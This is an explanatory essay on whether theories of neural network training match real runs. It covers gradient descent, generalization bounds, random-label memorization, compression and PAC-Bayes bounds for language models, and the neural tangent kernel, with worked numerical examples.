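# Do theoretical models of learning match how real neural networks train?

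## What a theory of training simplifies, and what it has to match

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers found most training methods by trial and error. A theory of training describes the process mathematically, in a form simple enough that someone can work out what training will produce and why.

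Every theory of training leaves something out to stay simple. It may treat the network as infinitely wide, the training steps as infinitely small, or the data as random numbers with a simple distribution. Whether a theory matches real networks depends on which of these idealizations make its predictions less accurate, and which predictions they affect.

### The parts of a training run

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a training run into architecture, data, task and learning rule.

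The architecture is the form of the function f(x; w), which turns an input x into an output using the weights w. Most architectures stack layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function (a common choice sets negative numbers to zero). A neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes, the width is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth is the number of layers. The openly documented language models in *Olmo 3* (2025) have widths of 4,096 (7 billion weights) and 5,120 (32 billion weights).

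The data are n examples, each an input xᵢ with its right answer yᵢ. For a language model the input is a stretch of text and the answer is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The task takes the form of a loss, an average of the errors on single examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The learning rule, in its plainest version, is gradient descent:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w), the gradient, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, the network f(x; w) = wx has a single weight. If it trains on one example, x = 2 with right answer 6, and the loss is ½(2w − 6)², then the gradient is 4(w − 3) and the best weight is 3. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the updates give 1.2, 1.92 and 2.35, and continue towards 3. With η = 0.6, the first update overshoots to 7.2, the second swings back to −2.88, and the weight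 moves further from 3 with every update.

Real training runs add several complications. Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step would take far too much computation, so each update uses a minibatch, a random sample of examples. This version of the rule is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that the minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, though any single minibatch gradient differs from it by a random amount. The weights' starting values, usually small and random, are called the initialization. The settings chosen before training, including the learning rate, minibatch size, width and depth, are called hyperparameters.

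As an example of current scale, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer network with 552 billion weights in its main body, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 45 trillion tokens. Each minibatch held 100.6 million tokens, so the run took about 450,000 updates if that size stayed constant. The learning rate rose for 2,000 updates to a peak of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ and then fell along a cosine curve. Instead of plain gradient descent, DeepSeek used Muon, an optimizer that builds each step from a running average of past gradients (momentum), together with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly during training.

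The goal of training is a low test error, the error on data the network has not trained on. A low error on the training examples is only a means to that, and the difference between the two errors is the generalization gap. The training examples alone don't determine the test error. Suppose they are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x passes through all of them, and so does y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) for any c. At x = 4 the line gives 4, while the curve with c = 1 gives 10. A learner that reliably picks the line has an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. In a neural network, this preference comes from the architecture, the initialization and the update rule acting together, without anyone specifying it explicitly. Explaining it is a large part of what a theory of training has to do.

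### Why there is anything left to explain

Engineers wrote the equations that govern neural network training, whereas in most sciences researchers have to find the governing equations. Engineers can also record every weight, gradient and intermediate value during a run. Simon and colleagues, who argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way, attribute the difficulty of explaining training to its complexity. Each weight's gradient depends on all the other weights, so nobody can solve the update equations one at a time. The equations are also nonlinear, and they contain the data. Anyone with access can read the training text, but no one has a usable formula for the distribution it comes from.

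One can always find out what a training run produces by running it. That yields the answer for one choice of hyperparameters, at full price, with no indication of what a different choice would have done. So theorists swap a hard part of the run for an easier one. The main substitutions are these:

| Idealization | What it replaces in a real run |
|---|---|
| A guarantee covering every function the network could represent | The one function that training finds |
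| A network that is linear in its weights | A network whose internal features change during training |
| Infinite width | Layers a few thousand neurons wide |
| Layers with no nonlinear functions between them | Nonlinear layers |
| Synthetic data, such as Gaussian random inputs | Text, images and code |
| Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps | A finite learning rate that follows a schedule |
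| Plain gradient descent with smooth random noise, or none | Minibatch sampling and an optimizer such as Muon |
| A Bayesian posterior, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights | A single run that ends at a single setting |
| Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor with unlimited computation | The entire network and its training |
| A fixed set of examples | Reinforcement learning, where the model's own outputs change the data |

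A theory can idealize a system and still be accurate. Physicists derive the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, for infinitely many particles, and it describes a finite tank of gas very well. Many theorists hope the same is true of neural networks. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, which says that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could supply. Nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

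In the one-weight network, gradient flow predicts that the weight moves smoothly to 3. This describes training fairly well at a learning rate of η = 0.1, but at η = 0.6 the weight diverges. Gradient flow gives the same prediction for both because η doesn't appear in its equation. More generally, *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) points out that gradient flow cannot capture any effect that depends on the learning rate multiplied by the sharpness (how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction). In the example the sharpness is 4, so the product is 0.4 in the run that converges and 2.4 in the run that diverges.

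Theories also tend to use several idealizations at once. Work on networks without nonlinearities usually also assumes gradient flow, simplified data and a carefully chosen initialization. When such a theory fails on a real network, it is hard to know which assumption is responsible, and when it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled. The result of taking one quantity to infinity can also depend on whether others grow with it. DeepSeek trained on roughly 80 tokens per weight in the main body of its network. Sending the number of weights to infinity with the dataset fixed drives that ratio to zero and gives a network that can fit all its training data perfectly. According to Simon and colleagues, this limit misses the way loss falls as real models grow. Letting weights and data grow together at a fixed ratio can give a different answer.

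### What counts as a match

Marion wants a model of gradient descent with large steps to be *tractable*, *faithful* and *predictive*. A tractable model is simple enough to analyse and takes little compute to simulate. A faithful one, in Marion's sense, tracks individual training trajectories, including brief transitional phases, rather than only reproducing their qualitative features. A predictive one suggests changes to the training procedure whose effects someone can test. These demands can conflict, since an exact copy of the training run would be perfectly faithful but no help. "Little compute" is also relative. At the coarsest setting, simulating Marion's own model takes about three times as much compute as the gradient descent it describes, but the model provides equations that people can reason about.

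Marion's standard of faithfulness suits a model of an optimizer. Applied to everything, it would fail theories that never set out to follow a trajectory, such as a theory of how loss depends on the amount of data. A more serviceable definition is that a model is faithful if its predictions agree with measurements on real training runs *at a stated level of match*. Roughly from most to least detailed, the levels are:

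1. the path of the weights through training;
2. the network's outputs on individual inputs;
3. averaged statistics, such as the loss or the sharpness;
4. the exponent of a power law, for instance how fast loss falls as the dataset grows;
5. the order of events, such as which patterns the network learns first.

A theory that gets the path of the weights right also gets the outputs, the loss and the sharpness right, since the weights determine all three. A theory that gets the outputs right also gets the loss right, but not necessarily the sharpness. Huang and Deng note that in some common networks, rescaling the weights can change the sharpness arbitrarily without changing any output. A match at one level also doesn't guarantee a match at the level above. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so a theory can predict every output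 correctly and still get the weights wrong. Likewise, two image classifiers can each get 900 of 1,000 test pictures right and still disagree on 200 of them. The levels at the bottom of the list are less closely connected. A theory might give the right exponent but get the loss wrong by a constant factor, and it may not predict the order of events at all.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) compares networks of different widths. On CIFAR-5m, a simple image task, networks of realistic width had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test inputs throughout training. On harder tasks (ImageNet, a large image collection, and language modelling), differences between widths grew as training went on. These results are encouraging for theories of infinite width, but a claim that such a theory matches real networks is incomplete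 without the quantity compared, the task and the length of training.

The finer levels aren't always harder to reach. Simon and colleagues cite models of full-batch gradient descent (no minibatches) that closely predict the path of the weights in realistic networks. Yet they know of no framework that can robustly predict power-law exponents from the data and the architecture before anyone runs the experiment.

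It matters how much a theory can predict before anyone has run the experiment. A researcher can fit a power law to ten small runs and extrapolate it to a large one. This predicts the large run's loss but doesn't explain the exponent, which came from the fit. Other theories need measurements from inside the network they describe, such as its gradients at initialization. The weakest case is an explanation that somebody devises after seeing the result, when several rival explanations would have fitted as well. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains of a "transfer gap", meaning that theorems about idealized limits rarely lead to observable predictions for real models, so no experiment can prove them irrelevant. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes deriving a "signature" from each theoretical idea, a measurable pattern that should appear in a modern network if the idea carries over, and then building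 an experiment to look for it.

### Who needs the answer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wants theory it can use to keep AI systems safe. Its agenda, *Learning Theory*, argues that aligning these systems with human goals requires steering the learning process, whereas current practice largely evaluates the finished model. If developers could forecast that a certain learning-rate schedule would push a model towards harmful behaviour, they could change the schedule before paying for the training run or causing harm. Such a forecast is only as reliable as the match between the theory and the actual run. Similarly, a proof about an idealized learner protects nobody if the real network differs from the ideal in a way that matters to the proof.

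AISI doesn't think the match is good enough yet. It sees "a significant gap between typical training setups and their theoretical models" and asks for a systematic catalogue of the practices that work for reasons nobody has established. Its examples are ordinary engineering:

- Minibatch noise might be essential, because it lets training explore, or it might be a mere by-product of saving computation.
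- Certain batch sizes, learning rates and schedules beat others, and it is unclear why.
- Normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to a standard size, help in very different kinds of network.
- Networks can keep their accuracy when training rounds their weights to a handful of possible values.

DeepSeek used a related kind of rounding when it trained with part of the model's working memory in four-bit numbers, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports only a marginal loss of performance. For each item in the catalogue, AISI would accept either a good theoretical understanding or reasonable assurance that not understanding it is inconsequential. The second outcome may be more realistic for many items.

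Researchers disagree about what sort of theory would provide this. One tradition, statistical learning theory, proves worst-case guarantees that the generalization gap will very probably stay below some bound, whatever distribution the data come from and whichever function the learner picks from a given class. The other tradition comes from statistical physics and calculates what happens in the typical case. *SETOL* (2025) criticizes statistical learning theory for failing to reproduce the measured shape of learning curves. It credits statistical physics with reproducing that shape well, but objects that for large modern networks the physics has so far offered qualitative analogies instead of testable numbers. Huang and Deng likewise find that worst-case guarantees often fail to explain how large networks behave in practice, and Simon and colleagues prefer accurate average-case predictions.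 One good reason to prefer such predictions is that they are easier to test. If a theory predicts a test error of 5% and the measurement is 12%, the theory is wrong, whereas a bound of 90% is compatible with both figures.

Safety work complicates the choice, because AISI warns that average-case arguments give little assurance when an attacker can push a model into a rare but dangerous state. This worst case differs from the one in a classical generalization bound, which holds for the worst data distribution but limits only the average error over inputs from that distribution. A network could therefore satisfy the bound and still fail every time on an input that an attacker selects.

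## Worst-case bounds on generalization

Statistical learning theory leaves out the training process. Its learner receives n examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and picks one function from a class F by some unspecified method. For a neural network, F might contain every function the network can compute with any setting of its weights. A generalization bound has to hold for whichever function the learner picks.

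If someone chooses a function before seeing the data, its training error estimates its test error the way a poll of a random sample estimates public opinion. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error exceeds the training error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which is 0.7 percentage points for n = 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.01. But a learner that searches through many functions may find one that fits the training data by luck. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin flips, somebody will probably get all ten right. So the bound has to hold at once for every function in F, the class the learner searches. This property is called uniform convergence, and the bound gets weaker as the class gets richer.

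### Measuring the richness of a class

Rademacher complexity, R(F), measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Take the n inputs, replace each label with a coin flip σᵢ = ±1, and find the function in F that agrees best with the flips:

R(F) = average over coin flips of max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

A class containing one function has R(F) = 0, since on average it matches half the flips. A class that can reproduce every possible labelling has R(F) = 1. An older measure, the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can do this for some sets of three points but for no set of four.

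For problems with two classes, LORIA's *Error bounds for binary classification based on Rademacher averages* gives the bound

test error ≤ training error + R(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

Both errors are fractions of misclassified examples, and R(F) is averaged over possible samples. δ is the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. The bound is useful when R(F) is small. In *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, Telgarsky (2021) warns that taking F to be every setting of a fixed architecture's weights often gives loose bounds that don't take the data into account.

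### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how rich these classes are in practice. They took CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (1.28 million in 1,000 classes), replaced the labels with random ones, and trained standard networks without changing the hyperparameters. These are the accuracies with no explicit regularization, such as weight decay:

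| Network and dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

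The networks memorized labels unrelated to the images. They also fitted CIFAR-10 after the researchers shuffled the pixels or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues report that random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor, which the essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* puts at 1.5 to 3.5. Regularization didn't reliably prevent memorization. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels.

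The Rademacher bound applies to two-class problems and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same behaviour in two-class versions of the task. If the network can fit any labels, R(F) is close to 1. With zero training error, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0 + 1 + 0.007 = 1.007. This is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. The small Inception network's measured test error was 14%.

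More data would make worst-case bounds informative only once there was too much for the network to memorize. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights. The small Inception network has 1.65 million, though its architecture differs from the one in the proof.

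The experiment is also evidence against a wider group of explanations. The same architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters gave a test error of 14% with true labels and 90% with random ones. If a bound on the gap between training and test error ignores the labels, it has to allow for the 90%, so it can't explain the 14%. This includes bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change a training algorithm's output.

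### Bounds that depend on the trained weights

One way to avoid this problem is to base the bound on properties of the weights that training found. A network fitted to true labels might stay closer to its initialization than one fitted to random labels, or have a larger margin, the amount by which the right class outscores the runner-up. Theorists derived many such bounds. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how they change with the amount of training data. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using one example per update. They stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

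The test error fell as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the dataset therefore cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least about 60%. The formulas divide by √n, but they also multiply by the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input) and by a measure of how far the weights have moved. The norm product grew in proportion to n, and the distance moved grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The bounds scaled better with larger minibatches, so this growth isn't universal, but a good explanation of generalization shouldn't get worse with more data in an ordinary training setup.

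Nagarajan and Kolter then considered the best case for uniform convergence, in which the class contains only functions that training produces from typical datasets. They constructed a problem where even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound:

1. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than n. The signal is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is Gaussian with a squared length of about 32.
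2. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become 2nu. Its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.
3. On a new input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 towards the right answer. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise and contributes only about ±32√(n/D), so for large enough D the classifier is almost always right.
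4. On a training input, the noise also matches its own copy in the weights. This adds about 32, for a score of 36.
5. Now reverse the noise in every training input and keep the signal and label. The score becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole reversed dataset wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a fraction δ of datasets, but the excluded datasets must be the same for every function. If δ is at most 1/4, then at least half the time neither the original nor its reversed partner is excluded. The bound then has to cover a classifier that has almost no test error but gets every example in the reversed version of its training data wrong, so the bound must be close to 1. Uniform convergence requires this guarantee about the reversed data even though nobody needs it.

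They found the same effect in a neural network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, trained to tell apart two spheres in 1,000 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell roughly as n^−0.5, where n is the number of training points. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified every moved point. Its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere.

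In these settings, no two-sided uniform convergence bound (one that limits the difference between test and training error in both directions) can explain generalization, even if we know exactly which functions training reaches. The result doesn't rule out a genuinely one-sided bound or other tools, such as weaker forms of stability. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) acknowledges that uniform convergence might also still work when training includes explicit regularization. This exception matters because large runs such as DeepSeek's use weight decay, which is a form of explicit regularization.

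Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that ordinary deep networks, like their examples, learn a decision boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities near the training data. Their result also does not contradict the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem concerns whole learning problems, so uniform convergence can still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular distribution.

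### Compression and soft preferences

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that suitable theory existed all along. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives every function h a prior weight P(h), with the weights summing to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n)

The bound depends on ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior probability of the learned function h, instead of on the size of the function class. If P(h) halves for each extra bit needed to write h down, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the length of the compressed file in bits. A trained network that fits its data and compresses well therefore has a generalization guarantee, even if the same architecture could represent many bad functions.

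With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, keeping the added term to 10 percentage points requires compressing the network to about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes. PAC-Bayes bounds ease this requirement by considering a distribution Q over networks. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the KL divergence between Q and the prior, which is small when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, because the weights then don't have to be specified exactly. Wilson cites a 2022 PAC-Bayes bound that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of weights at no more than 16.6%, with 95% probability. By comparison, the best small Inception network in the random-label study had a measured error of 11%.

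These bounds are also vacuous for networks that memorize random labels, as they should be, because such networks have learned nothing useful. Specifying 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorized them can't be compressed much below that size. The added term is then at least 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous. Wilson reports that in 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy found non-vacuous bounds for ordinary MNIST and vacuous ones for a noisy version.

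Wilson explains this as a soft inductive bias, in which the learner can represent almost anything but prefers simple functions among those that fit. One example is a very high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x, say by multiplying the squared coefficient of xʲ by 2ʲ. For the three points in the earlier example, the line y = x has a penalty of 2, while the cubic x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) has a penalty of 476. A degree-150 polynomial with this kind of penalty recovers simple patterns from structured data and can still fit pure noise.

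This reproduces benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. Wilson also reproduces the noisy-label results on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, so the behavior isn't unique to networks. Similarly, in the random-label study, Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method and no regularization, and got a test error of only 1.2%.

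Wilson is right that memorizing noise and generalizing from real data are compatible within established theory. But the compression bound takes the trained network's file size as an input. It doesn't predict from the architecture and update rule that training will find a compressible network, and Wilson says it is an open question why larger models favour compressible solutions. One proposal, which leads to the Bayesian accounts of training discussed later, is that these solutions occupy more of the space of weights.

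A guarantee for a compressed network may not cover the original. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noise weights gives a small classifier with a good bound, but no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. They suggest that compression may succeed on real networks by removing similar irregularities. If so, the bound explains why the compressed network generalizes but only partly explains why the original does.

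### What the bounds for language models explain

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first such bounds for language models, with up to about 800 million weights. It counted whole documents as examples, which left n so small that only extremely compressed models qualified, and these produced ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so they used an inequality for martingales, which needs only the surprise in each token given the text before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, rounding each weight to two bits was enough compression:

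| Model | Bound on loss, bits per token | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These guarantees cover models that write fluent text, which is a real advance. Simple word statistics can't account for them. On a different dataset, Lotfi and colleagues got a bound of 7.6 bits per token for a small GPT-2 model, while the best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts from only the last few tokens, was 10.5.

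Still, the table ranks the models in the wrong order. Larger LLaMA models have a lower training loss, but at two bits per weight, having 70 billion weights adds roughly 20 percentage points to the error bound, compared with about 6 for 7 billion weights. Someone choosing a model by its guarantee would pick the smallest. The guarantee also doesn't cover new contexts, because it averages over contexts from the dataset and applies only to redrawing the next token. However, Lotfi and colleagues found that an estimate of the bounded quantity closely tracked GPT-2 models' performance on other tasks.

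A non-vacuous bound therefore shows that a model has learned regularities that hold beyond its training sample, and it identifies compressibility as one sufficient cause. In terms of the levels of match, it bounds an averaged statistic from one side only.

### When each example appears only once

Large language models usually train for about one pass through their data. If every minibatch is fresh, the current weights don't depend on it, so the loss on that minibatch just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The running training loss and the test loss then agree up to sampling noise, however rich the class of functions is. That leaves almost no generalization gap to explain, and the remaining question is why the loss falls as quickly as it does.

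Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) begin *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* by observing that the generalization gap in this regime is extremely small. Their bound depends mainly on the number of bits needed to store the model per training token. In a typical case (20 tokens per weight, three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens), it allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token, where a nat is 1.44 bits. Added to a training loss of around 2 nats, this is still well below the 11 nats of random guessing, so the bound is far from vacuous. But it allows the model to give the right token, on a geometric average, only about a sixth of the probability it does in training. With 80 tokens per weight, as in DeepSeek's run, the allowed gap would fall to roughly 0.6 nats if nothing else changes.

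Unlike the LLaMA2 bounds, this one improves with scale. When weights and tokens grow together, the storage needed per token stays fixed, while the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights does less damage. Finzi and colleagues checked these trends on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The bound gets the direction of the trend right and gives a reason why overfitting doesn't outweigh the gains from scale. But nearly all of the test loss is training loss, which the bound doesn't explain.

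Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, use one-pass training to study networks that do reuse their data. They compare a "real world" network, which sees the same examples repeatedly, with an "ideal world" copy that takes the same number of steps on fresh examples:

real test error = ideal test error + (real test error − ideal test error)

If a network's test error is nearly the same whether it trains on limited or unlimited data for the same number of steps, it generalizes well from limited data because it learns quickly from unlimited data. "The Deep Bootstrap Framework" tested this with six million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. The real-world networks made 100 passes over 50,000 images, and the ideal-world ones made a single pass over five million. The paper measured error as the probability a network gives to wrong answers, and ended each comparison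 when the real-world network's training error reached 1%. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, the two versions often finished with test errors within 3 percentage points of each other.

The match doesn't extend to test loss, which differed drastically between the two worlds because networks trained to convergence on repeated data become overconfident. The gap in error was also larger with few examples or without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images), and it can be large in linear regression.

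When the gap is small, a theory needs to explain how fast the network learns. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that can represent all the same functions and more. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network had a much lower test error. It had almost the same advantage when both networks trained on fresh images, where neither could gain by memorizing. The convolutional network learned faster, and explaining why requires a theory of how a network's outputs change with each update.

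## Treating the network as linear in its weights

A network's outputs depend on its weights in a complicated, nonlinear way. Over a short enough distance, though, any smooth function looks like a straight line. If the weights stay close to their initial values w₀, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

∇f(x; w₀) lists how fast the output on x changes as each weight increases. The right-hand side is the linearized network, which is linear in the weights but can be a very nonlinear function of x. Training it amounts to linear regression with the entries of ∇f(x; w₀) as the fixed features of each input x.

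The linear approximation becomes inaccurate when training moves the weights too far from their starting values, as it can in a network with two weights, f(x) = abx. Suppose both weights start at 1 and the network trains on one example, x = 2 with correct output 6. The linearized version, x(a + b − 1), fits the example at a = b = 2, but the real network outputs 8 with those weights. The real network fits the example at a = b = √3, about 1.73.

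### How training on one example changes the others

Write rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error on example i, called the residual, and let the loss be ½Σᵢ rᵢ². Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity −Σⱼ rⱼ∇f(xⱼ). By the chain rule, the output on xᵢ changes at a rate equal to ∇f(xᵢ) times that velocity:

drᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

In matrix form this is dr/dt = −Kr. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced K in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x.

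The equation is exact for any smooth network under gradient flow, as long as K is computed from the current weights. K therefore changes as a real network trains, but it stays constant in the linearized network, which makes the equation solvable. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue λ, to e^(−λt) of its initial size after time t.

Suppose two training examples have K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The error they share, in the direction (1, 1), has eigenvalue 3, and the difference between their errors, in the direction (1, −1), has eigenvalue 1. At time 1 the shared part has shrunk to e^(−3), about 5% of its initial size, and the difference to e^(−1), about 37%. If the residuals start at (1, 0), they are then about (0.21, −0.16). Reducing the error on the first example has temporarily created an error on the second, which started with none.

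After long enough training both errors vanish, and the prediction on a new input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where X stands for the training inputs and f₀ for the initial network. This is kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from similarities between inputs. If f₀ is zero, the two training answers are 3 and 0, and the new input has a kernel value of 1.5 with each of them, the prediction is 1.5.

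### Why wide networks barely move

Now widen the two-weight network to N neurons:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼbⱼx

If every weight starts at +1 or −1, with half of the products aⱼbⱼ positive and half negative, the output starts at zero and gradient flow has an exact solution. By the time the network fits the same example, K has grown by a factor of √(1 + 9/N). This factor is 2.35 for two neurons, 1.04 for a hundred and 1.0005 for ten thousand. With ten thousand neurons, each weight has moved by only about 0.015.

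The weights can move so little because there are so many of them. Each one moves a distance proportional to 1/√N, and the formula multiplies its effect by another 1/√N, but the N effects add up to a change in the output that doesn't shrink as N grows. Jacot and colleagues proved more generally that, as the width of a fully connected network goes to infinity, K stops depending on the random initial weights and stays constant throughout training.

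Theorists call this the lazy regime, a name from work by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, who showed that large width is not its only cause. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant has a similar effect, because training then needs only small weight changes. Simon and colleagues reproduce one of the Chizat group's experiments with a network of 200 neurons. The loss fell while the weights hardly moved when the multiplier was 30, whereas at 0.1 the weights grew and lined up with the directions that mattered for the task.

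### What a proof of convergence requires

If K were constant and all its eigenvalues positive, the training error would fall to zero exponentially. Proving the same for a finite network requires showing that K changes very little. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a version of this proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and has three main stages.

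1. **Concentration.** At initialization, K is an average of N/2 independent random matrices, one for each pair of neurons. With enough pairs the average is close to its expected value. If the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel is at least λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the actual kernel is then very probably at least λ₀/2.
2. **Small movement.** While K stays close to its initial value, the error shrinks exponentially. The weights move at a speed proportional to the error, so they cover only a limited distance, which is proportional to 1/√N for each neuron.
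3. **Bootstrap.** The argument so far is circular, because K stays stable only if the weights move little, and the weights move little only if K is stable. To escape the circle, suppose there is a first moment when K has drifted too far. Until then the error was shrinking on schedule, so the weights had moved too little to cause that much drift. Hence there is no such moment.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of squared errors at time t is at most e^(−λ₀t/2) times its initial value. The required width depends on the labels only through their overall size, so the theorem covers random labels as well as true ones. This helps explain why gradient descent can memorize noise, but the theorem does not bound test error.

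Zhu assumes gradient flow, squared loss and a smooth, bounded nonlinearity such as tanh, which excludes the common choice of setting negative numbers to zero (ReLU). The biases, constants that neurons add to their inputs, stay frozen during training. The neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel. The proof also assumes that λ₀ is positive, which Zhu estimates numerically but does not prove for a specific initialization. For small synthetic datasets and δ = 0.01, the theorem needs these widths:

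| Training examples | Neurons needed for concentration | Neurons needed to limit drift |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The number of neurons needed to meet the drift requirement grows roughly as n⁴/λ₀⁴, where n is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it would be around 10²⁹, even if λ₀ stayed the same.

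These widths are sufficient for the proof, but the conclusion may hold at much smaller ones. Writing the argument in Lean showed that some of the bounds are loose. The standard proof uses a crude upper bound on the variance of the random matrices. By Zhu's estimates, a sharper classical bound would cut the width needed for the concentration step by a factor of 36 to 121, although the drift step would still determine the overall width. The bound on the linearization error also depends on how one measures distance between weight settings. If the measure is the largest change in any single neuron, the usual bound grows as √N, whereas Euclidean distance gives a bound that shrinks as 1/√N.

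### When networks look linear in practice

Experiments find nearly linear behaviour at much smaller widths. Samarin, Roth and Belius summarize the early experiments in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020). Jacot and colleagues found good agreement with the linear approximation on MNIST digits, using fully connected networks of width 10,000. In 2019 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues trained networks on very small datasets, of at most 256 examples, and found that the linearized version closely tracked individual outputs and even individual weights.

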